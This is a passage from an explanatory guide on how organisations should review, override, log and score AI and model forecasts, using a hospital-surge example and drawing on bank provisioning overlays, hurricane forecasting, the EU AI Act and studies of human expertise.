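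- **Epistemic access.** The reviewer knows enough about the situation, the system and the likely effects of each action. Here that includes knowing which inputs the forecast used and how many beds have nurses.
- **Self-control.** The reviewer can choose an action and carry it out. Someone who has to approve 40 forecasts in an afternoon may lack the time and attention.
- **Fitting intentions.** The reviewer wants to prevent the harm, rather than to meet a target or avoid a row.

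Sterz and colleagues derive these conditions from theories of moral responsibility, and their argument about what oversight requires hasn't been tested in practice. An organisation can meet all four conditions and still have a reviewer who misjudges the epidemic. But the conditions are useful for finding oversight that can't work. For example, they warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does nothing. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than people who had a meaningful choice.

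Small obstacles can matter as much as formal powers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Many organisations create this obstacle by requiring a form for each override but only a click for each acceptance. The authority should ask for a few written sentences in both cases.

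### Blame, targets and optimism

An official's personal interest can differ sharply from the authority's. Suppose the official cares only about blame and expects as much of it for an empty hospital as for a missed surge. They will then open the hospital only if a surge is more likely than not, so their personal threshold is 50%, three times the authority's. The general formula for the threshold is

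*B*ₑ / (*B*ₑ + *B*ₛ)

where *B*ₑ is the blame for an empty hospital and *B*ₛ the blame for a missed surge. To bring the threshold down to 16.7%, a missed surge would have to bring five times as much blame, because it wastes 50 million and an empty hospital wastes 10 million.

The AI forecast can push the threshold further in the wrong direction. An official who accepted the 10% forecast can cite it if a surge comes, but one who overrode it has no such excuse if the hospital stays empty. If following the forecast halves the blame for a missed surge, the threshold rises to 67%. Managers can reduce this effect by judging officials on what they knew at the time, and by asking for reasons both for accepting a forecast and for overriding it.

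Targets distort overrides too. A sales director who has promised 10% growth can ask a planner to "take another look" at a forecast of 4%, and the planner soon learns that raising the forecast ends the requests. Optimism alone can have the same effect, as it seems to have had on the planners who kept raising sales forecasts that were already too high. A health authority near the end of its budget year might find reasons to doubt a forecast that would require spending. Such motives are hard to prove in a single case, but bank supervisors have found signs of them by comparing many banks.

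### Bank provisions for risks without a history

Banks have more experience than almost anyone else in adjusting models for unprecedented events. IFRS 9, an international accounting standard, requires them to set money aside for loans they expect to go bad, before any borrower has missed a payment. Suppose a bank has lent €1 billion to exporters, and its model predicts that 2% of the loans will default within a year and that the bank will lose 40% of the value of each. The provision is then 2% × 40% × €1 billion, or €8 million.

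If a trade war begins, the model's data may include nothing similar. Staff who judge that 5% of the loans will default can add €12 million to the model's result, bringing it to €20 million. This is called an overlay or post-model adjustment. Overlays became common during the COVID-19 pandemic, when banks had no data on how borrowers fare in a lockdown.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, reviewed the provisions of 51 banks from November 2022 and again in 2024. In *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024), the ECB supports overlays in principle. It considers them better than adding a new risk to a statistical model with too little data, which damages the model, and much better than ignoring the risk. Some banks claimed their old models already covered new risks through forecasts of national income. The ECB rejected this because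 a trade war can bankrupt exporters even if national income doesn't fall.

Overlays made up about a quarter of the provisions on loans that borrowers were still repaying normally. Many people had expected this share to shrink as data on the pandemic accumulated, but the ECB saw no downward trend. It thought this plausible because new risks, such as energy shortages and inflation, kept appearing and could lead banks to replace old overlays with new ones. However, the share could also stay level because nobody removed the old overlays, and outsiders can't tell which happened without a date and a reason for each overlay.

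The ECB was more critical of how banks chose the amounts. Reliance on overlays varied widely, partly because some banks used methods they couldn't substantiate or relied too much on purely subjective estimates. Many also used information about a new risk in one part of the calculation but ignored it in another. Under IFRS 9, once a loan has become significantly riskier, the bank must provide for losses over the loan's whole life rather than just the next year. If the exporters' loans run for five years with a 5% risk of default each year, about 23% will default eventually. Ignoring repayments and interest, the bank should then set aside about €90 million. If it accepts the 5% but still counts only one year of losses, it sets aside €20 million.

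The ECB also found a sign that profits influence overlays. Banks with higher profits before provisions had larger overlays, while the models' provisions showed no such relationship. A bank can use an overlay to set aside extra money in a good year and release it in a bad one, which makes its profits look steadier. If the reason were instead that profitable banks lend to riskier customers, the models' provisions should have been higher at those banks too. The analysis covers 51 banks at a single date, so it is evidence of a pattern but doesn't prove that any particular bank smoothed its profits. A column published by GARP, a risk managers' association, lists the concern about earnings manipulation among the ECB's "fallacies" and calls the ECB's tone alarmist.

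*European regulators turn up the heat on IFRS 9 model overlays* reports that the European Banking Authority and the Bank of England also raised similar concerns about overlays within a few weeks in late 2023. Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks 2026* (2026) found that overlays were declining on average in banks' 2025 results, even though trade tensions and geopolitical risks persisted. The decline could mean that models now account for the risks the overlays covered, that feared losses never came, or that banks wanted to report higher profits.

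The lesson for the hospital authority is that an override needs a method as well as a reason. "Care-home clusters are three times as likely before a surge" is a method that others can check and dispute, whereas "We added 15 points for care homes" is the kind of estimate the ECB objected to.

### How weather forecasters depart from guidance

Weather services treat departing from a model as part of a forecaster's job. At the US National Hurricane Center, a forecaster compares the models, often starts from an average of the best ones, and then sets the official track and intensity. With each full advisory, the forecaster publishes a discussion, signed by name, that explains the choice and commonly says where and why it differs from the models. The next full advisory replaces the forecast six hours later, and the centre checks its accuracy after the season.

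The centre's forecasters usually avoid changing a track sharply from one advisory to the next. If the models jump 200 miles west, the official forecast may move only part of the way, in case they jump back. Emergency managers can't keep reversing evacuations, so stability has some value. But the official forecast lags when the models are right. A health authority faces the same choice if its forecast swings between 10% and 25% from week to week. It should decide in advance how large or lasting a change must be before it acts.

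Local offices of the US National Weather Service start from the same guidance, the National Blend of Models, which combines many forecasts statistically. Forecasters can edit the result where they have reason to, and they coordinate with neighbouring offices so that the forecast doesn't change abruptly at the boundary between them. A good default leaves them more time for dangerous weather, where edits matter most.

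The health authority can copy the signature, the written reason and the short period for which each forecast is valid, but not the feedback that teaches hurricane forecasters when their departures from the models tend to be right.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties overlap with the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, though the law doesn't address a reviewer's motives in the same way.

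Whether Article 14 applies depends on what a system is for. The Act's Annex III covers systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness, price life or health insurance, judge eligibility for public benefits, estimate a person's risk of offending, or prioritise emergency patients. It also covers safety components of electricity, gas and water supply and of road traffic. It normally doesn't cover forecasts of sales or of next week's weather. It probably doesn't cover a regional forecast of hospital demand either, even though a mistake could cost 60 million, because the forecast doesn't assess individual patients. It would cover a tool that used the same data to decide which emergency patients to treat first.

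The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the AI Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Holistic AI's *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't* lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

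On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American bank regulators replaced their best-known guidance on models, SR 11-7 of 2011. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which means critical review by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. It also recommends clear responsibilities. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before anyone has validated it, the guidance recommends that the bank tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. When a model stops performing as expected, the bank may need an overlay, an adjustment or a new model.

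The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so it wouldn't cover a language-model forecaster. Its definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic, such as dividing one by ten to get the 10% in the hospital case. A bank that reviewed only what the guidance covers could leave both kinds of forecast unreviewed, although the guidance tells banks to decide on suitable controls for other tools. KPMG reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

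In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital needs. Under the statement, a senior manager should take overall responsibility for model risk, and banks should document, justify and review post-model adjustments.

These banking rules do not bind health authorities, but a health authority could adopt effective challenge voluntarily. The requirement that reviewers have standing is hard to meet. A junior analyst, for example, may have the expertise and independence to see that the ten outbreaks are a poor comparison, but have no way to make the director listen.

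### A workable set of roles

The authority needs one named person responsible for the decision, and a named deputy. A committee can advise, but if eight people approve a forecast, each may assume another has checked it. The person responsible should be able to commit the money, and should not be the model's developer or the manager whose budget pays for the hospital.

A second reviewer is worth having for any change to the forecast that alters the action. In the hospital case, that includes even a move from 16% to 17%, because the hospital would then open. When the stakes are that high, the second reviewer should also check decisions to accept the forecast, since otherwise reviewers could avoid scrutiny by accepting it.

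A second reviewer adds less protection if both reviewers read the same material. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians gave up a right answer for the system's wrong one in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. If two physicians erred independently at that rate, both would be wrong 13% of the time. But 15 of the 17 mistakes came when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer. If both physicians saw the same citations and read them the same way, both would be wrong about 21% of the time. The second reviewer should therefore look for separate evidence, such as by calling wards instead of rereading the forecast's sources.

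The second reviewer should also make an estimate before seeing the first reviewer's. In *AI Consilium*, Koshy, Olson and colleagues tested a related arrangement with 70 clinicians. The clinician and an AI system each made a diagnosis, and the system then set out where they agreed and disagreed. Having the AI give the first or the second opinion improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but the collaboration did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

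For the doctor's report about care homes, the record of an override could be as short as this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision owner | Director of public health; deputy named |
| Change | From 10% to 25% |
| Reason and method | Care-home clusters, missing from the data feed; three times as likely before a surge |
| Source | The doctor's report, confirmed with the homes |
| Second reviewer | An epidemiologist from another region, who made a separate estimate first |
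| Expires | In seven days, or when the feed includes care homes |
| If nobody reviews it in time | Reserve the site |

The expiry date prevents an old correction from distorting a new forecast. If the supplier adds care homes to the data feed the following week and the instruction to triple the odds still applies, the authority will count the doctor's report twice. Seven days is a sensible limit when patient numbers double every week. A correction for a slower process could last longer.

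An override can also expire while its reason still holds. If a fire has closed 250 beds, returning automatically to a forecast that assumes they are open would be dangerous. The override's owner should get a reminder a day or two before it expires and renew it only after someone has confirmed that the beds are still closed. Each renewal should require a new check, because otherwise the override could last as long as some banks' overlays.

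The authority also needs a default for when nobody can review a forecast in time, such as on a holiday weekend. An action that does reasonably well whether or not the forecast is right is a better default than accepting the forecast automatically, which would turn every delay into an approval. Under the earlier assumption that a signal such as virus in waste water gives timely warning of 80% of surges and a false alarm in 10% of other cases, reserving the site for 2 million is the cheapest option when the chance of a surge is between about 7% and 37%. The authority could therefore instruct the duty manager to reserve the site if a forecast falls in that range and neither the owner nor the deputy responds within 24 hours. The duty manager needs written authority to spend the 2 million, or the default will in practice be to do nothing.

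## Recording and scoring overrides when outcomes are few

A signed record and an expiry date show the duty manager which forecast is in force today. To judge later whether the override was a good idea, the authority needs a fuller log, written before anyone knows whether the surge came.

### What to write down before the outcome

Every organisation should at least record the software's forecast, the final forecast and what happened, according to SAS's *Judgmental adjustments to the forecast*, a post by a maker of forecasting software. It adds that recording the forecast after each step is much better. A rare decision produces too few numbers to average, so the log also needs the reason for the change and a way to check it:

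| Entry | Hospital case |
|---|---|
| Question | Will more than 600 patients need a bed on any day in the next three months? |
| AI forecast | 10%, with the date, the model's version and its list of inputs |
| Reviewer's own estimate | 20%, written before seeing the AI forecast |
| Final figure | 25% |
| Reason | Care-home clusters, missing from the data feed; three times as likely before a surge |
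| Decision | Reserve the site for 2 million |
| What would show the reason wrong | Fewer than 20 care-home residents need a hospital bed in the next 14 days |

The question is how many patients need a bed, whether or not they get one, so that opening the temporary hospital doesn't change the answer. The last entry matters most in the short run because the authority can check it within two weeks.

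The authority should also log the forecasts it accepts, because a log of overrides alone would omit cases where a reviewer had good reason to step in and didn't.

Without such a log, hindsight distorts the evidence. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand, and they misremember their own forecasts in the same direction. Suppose the official said 25% but didn't write it down, and sincerely remembers saying 40% after a surge or 15% after a quiet winter. If the true chance was 25%, the remembered forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.107, compared with 0.188 for the actual forecast and 0.21 for the AI's 10%. Faulty memory would make the official's improvement on the AI look more than four times as large as the real improvement of 0.0225.

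Hindsight also affects the people who judge the official. The care-home clusters look like an obvious warning if a surge follows, and like noise if the temporary hospital stands empty. After a surge, an inquiry may overlook the dozen other reports that week that came to nothing.

### Forecast value added

Companies often score adjustments by their forecast value added, which is the accuracy of the adjusted forecast minus that of the original. In *FVA*, Gilliland (2013) defines it more broadly as the change in a performance measure due to one step or person in the forecasting process. In his example, a naive forecast that next week's sales will equal last week's has an average error of 50%. A statistical model cuts the error to 40%, and managers' overrides raise it to 42%. The model has added 10 percentage points of accuracy and the managers have taken away 2, so the company could get better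 forecasts and save the managers' time by dropping the overrides.

This works because the cases repeat. A company that forecasts 100 products every week has 5,200 records after a year. A health authority that forecasts weekly admissions at 20 hospitals has 1,040, although records from neighbouring weeks or hospitals resemble each other.

Averages can hide large differences between products. At Newell Rubbermaid, a maker of household goods, the model beat the naive forecast by five points on average but did considerably worse on many individual products. Gilliland also warns that small differences may be due to chance. Such figures have led some companies to change their routines. Tempur-Pedic, a mattress maker, had required its salespeople to adjust every forecast. Their manager instead challenged them to "beat the nerd in the corner" by improving on the computer's forecasts, and they made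 fewer pointless changes.

### Why one hospital decision needs 133 others

Suppose the AI forecast is 10%, the reviewer says 25%, and 25% is right. If a surge comes, the AI's Brier score is 0.81 and the reviewer's is 0.5625, so the reviewer gains 0.2475. If no surge comes, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0625, and the reviewer loses 0.0525. The expected gain per case is

0.25 × 0.2475 − 0.75 × 0.0525 = 0.0225

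The two possible results are 0.30 apart, so the standard deviation of the gain is 0.30 × √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.13. Over *n* independent cases, the standard error of the average gain is 0.13/√*n*. Analysts commonly want an average to be at least twice its standard error before they believe it isn't chance. The expected gain reaches that level when

0.0225 = 2 × 0.13/√*n*

which gives an *n* of about 133. An authority with one such decision a year would wait more than a century. Even then, the observed average would fall short about half the time, because luck can push it either way. For an 80% chance of passing the test, the authority would need about 270 cases.

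The number depends mainly on the size of the change. If the AI forecast is *a* and the reviewer's figure *r* is right, the number of cases is

*n* = 16*r*(1 − *r*)/(*r* − *a*)²

A correct change from 10% to 40% would take about 43 cases to confirm, and one from 10% to 14% would take about 1,200.

Ten more outbreaks would do little to show whether the reviewer or the AI is right. The reviewer would score better than the AI over those ten if at least two had surges. That happens 76% of the time if the reviewer's 25% is right, but also 26% of the time if the AI's 10% is right.

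Scoring by money saved instead of Brier score doesn't solve the problem either. Opening the hospital saves 50 million if a surge comes and wastes 10 million if it doesn't. If the chance of a surge is 25%, opening saves an average of 5 million compared with doing nothing, with a standard deviation of about 26 million, so the same test needs 108 cases.

### Short questions, pooled records and checklists

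The authority can get feedback sooner by asking short-term questions that depend on the same assumption as the override. If the care-home clusters point to a surge, more residents should need hospital beds within two weeks, and clusters should appear in other districts. The reviewer and the model can both forecast these outcomes, and the authority can score their forecasts.

Accurate short-term forecasts may still be weak evidence that a reviewer can predict the surge, since the reviewer could be right about every care home and wrong about the region's hospitals. The short-term questions also share causes, so their results are not independent. If the gains on any two have a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions provide about as much information as three independent ones.

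A tournament on threats such as pandemics and nuclear war ran into similar limits. The organisers collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022, partly to learn whether short-term accuracy was linked to people's forecasts of long-term risk. Three years later, only 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, as the organisers report in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on those 38. Their scores therefore give little reason to prefer either group's view of the long term.

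Organizations can also get more cases by pooling their records. Twenty health authorities with one comparable override a year would have 133 in under seven years if they all worded the question the same way and logged the same entries. In practice it would take longer, because one epidemic can hit all twenty at once. Researchers who study sales forecasts already pool data. Fildes and colleagues, for example, combined the public data from earlier studies.

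A pooled average can also hide good overrides among bad ones. Suppose every reviewer raises the forecast from 10% to 25%. Half have a real reason, and the true chance in their cases is 25%, while the other half are merely nervous, and the true chance in theirs is 10%. The first half gain 0.0225 per case on average and the second half lose the same amount, so the pooled value added is zero however many cases there are. The authorities should therefore sort overrides by type of reason, for instance separating those based on confirmed facts from those based on general unease.

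Judging the process needs no outcome at all. The authority can fix a short checklist in advance:

- Did the reviewer write down an estimate before seeing the AI forecast?
- Did they name a fact that the model lacked, and confirm it?
- Did they explain the size of the change?
- Did they say what would show the reason wrong?

Someone who doesn't know the outcome should answer these questions, preferably in the week of the decision. One danger is that reviewers may learn to write entries that pass. Reviewers who pass also may not make better forecasts of unprecedented events, since most of the evidence behind such a list comes from repeated decisions. The authority can at least try the list on its weekly admissions forecasts and see whether adjustments that pass improve the forecasts more than those that fail.

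### Reciprocal scoring

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) argues that where feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find, forecasters should also earn credit for predicting other forecasters' judgements.

The main version is called reciprocal scoring. An organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into groups that can't communicate. Each person earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If everyone expects the other group to work hard and come close to the truth, the best way to predict its median is to estimate the truth. The authority could then reward careful answers to questions that nobody can settle, such as how many patients would have died if it had left the hospital closed.

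Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers offered one group prizes for accuracy, another for coming close to a panel of superforecasters' forecasts, and a third at random. The first two groups' central estimates were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the third group's. On full forecast ranges, the group rewarded for matching the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for accuracy.

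*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring. The participants predicted a separate panel of experts, whereas in the full method two groups predict each other.

A second study did use two such groups. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. Karger and colleagues told them to assume that each policy began at once and that nothing else changed, so that the forecasts would be causal rather than conditional. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. The ranking could still be right, but the teams made a large error in the same direction even though they agreed with each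 other.

Private information is the biggest difficulty for overrides. A forecaster who alone knows about the care-home clusters will score better by ignoring them, because the other group's median won't reflect them. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share what they find. If each person has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that everyone misses it is 0.5% in a team of 50 and 59% in a panel of five. A small authority would do better to give both groups the doctor's report before they start. It would then learn how skilled forecasters weigh the report, which is what it needs to know about the move from 10% to 25%.

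Groups can also agree without doing any work, for example by all settling on the published 10%. Two groups that consult the same chatbot might do this without meaning to. The organiser can require everyone to contribute to their team's discussion and can reward good written reasons, though neither measure rules out laziness. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

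### Testing whether reviewers know something the model doesn't

Forecast value added can be negative even when people have useful knowledge. A doctor may be less accurate than a risk score overall and still notice something important that the score leaves out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that looks for such knowledge directly:

1. Find pairs of past cases with identical, or nearly identical, recorded inputs.
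2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions. Leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Calculate the expert's average error after the swaps.
4. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

Suppose two patients have the same age, oxygen level and test results, and a doctor predicts a long stay for only one of them. If the doctor is using nothing beyond those inputs, the choice between them is arbitrary, and swapping the predictions should improve accuracy as often as it reduces it. An analyst can test this by repeatedly swapping predictions at random within such pairs. If the real predictions are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled ones, the analyst concludes that the doctor's judgements contain information about the outcome that no algorithm could extract from those inputs. This result doesn't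 show whether the doctor is more accurate than the algorithm, or how to combine the two.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were right in 55% of cases, while a simple rule based on a nine-input risk score was right in 60%. The rule caught 98% of the patients who turned out to need hospital care, and the doctors caught 99%. Yet the doctors could tell apart patients whose nine inputs were identical. Among 250 such pairs, swapping the decisions would have added errors in 12 and removed errors in one. A result that good would occur by chance about three times in a thousand.

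With only 100 pairs, the evidence was inconclusive (five swaps against one, *p* = 0.061). The other 94 pairs provided no evidence because the doctors had treated both patients alike or the patients had the same outcome.

In simulations where every pair was informative, a test with 1,200 cases had an 80% chance of detecting an expert who was right about 60% of the time (guessing would score 50%). With 200 cases, the expert had to be right about 75% of the time for the test to have the same chance. Real data contain many uninformative pairs, so an organisation will probably need at least several hundred cases, and often more than a thousand. Failing to reject with fewer cases is weak evidence that the experts know nothing extra.

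The test can detect expertise that isn't there when pairs are poorly matched. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues gave an imaginary expert no extra information and paired all 500 cases, however different they were. The test wrongly detected expertise every time. The test also doesn't account for decisions that change the outcome, so its result would be hard to interpret if admitting a patient prevented the complication the doctor had predicted.

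### Changing the model and the right to override

If reviewers keep supplying the same fact, it should be added to the model. For example, if a third of the log's entries mention care homes, the authority should add care homes to the data feed, retrain the model and stop correcting for them by hand. The Federal Reserve's guidance for banks likewise treats user feedback as a way to improve a model. But if nobody recorded care-home clusters in the ten past outbreaks, the model can't learn their effect, and a person will have to keep estimating it. A fire that closes 250 beds is too rare to be worth modelling.

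The log may also reveal a consistent bias in people's changes. If hospital managers typically raise the weekly admissions forecast by 40 when 20 would have been right, the authority can halve their changes automatically. Fildes and colleagues found that a procedure for removing bias from adjusted sales forecasts made them more accurate.

The right to override should depend on the kind of change. If doctors' estimates of length of stay pass the expertise test, the authority can give them more weight in the forecast. If small changes to weekly admissions forecasts have added no value across a thousand records, it can stop people from making them. It should still allow changes based on confirmed facts, such as a closed ward, because a thousand ordinary weeks include few such cases and provide little evidence of how well people handle them.

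A single outcome is a poor basis for any of these changes. Suppose a manager thinks the reviewer's 25% and the model's 10% are equally likely to be right. By Bayes' rule, a surge raises the reviewer's chance of being right from 50% to 71%, while no surge lowers it only to 45%. If the manager withdrew the right to override whenever no surge came, a reviewer whose 25% was exactly right would lose it three times out of four. When no surge comes, the manager can draw better questions from the log, such as whether the care homes had confirmed the clusters and how many residents needed a bed in the following two weeks.
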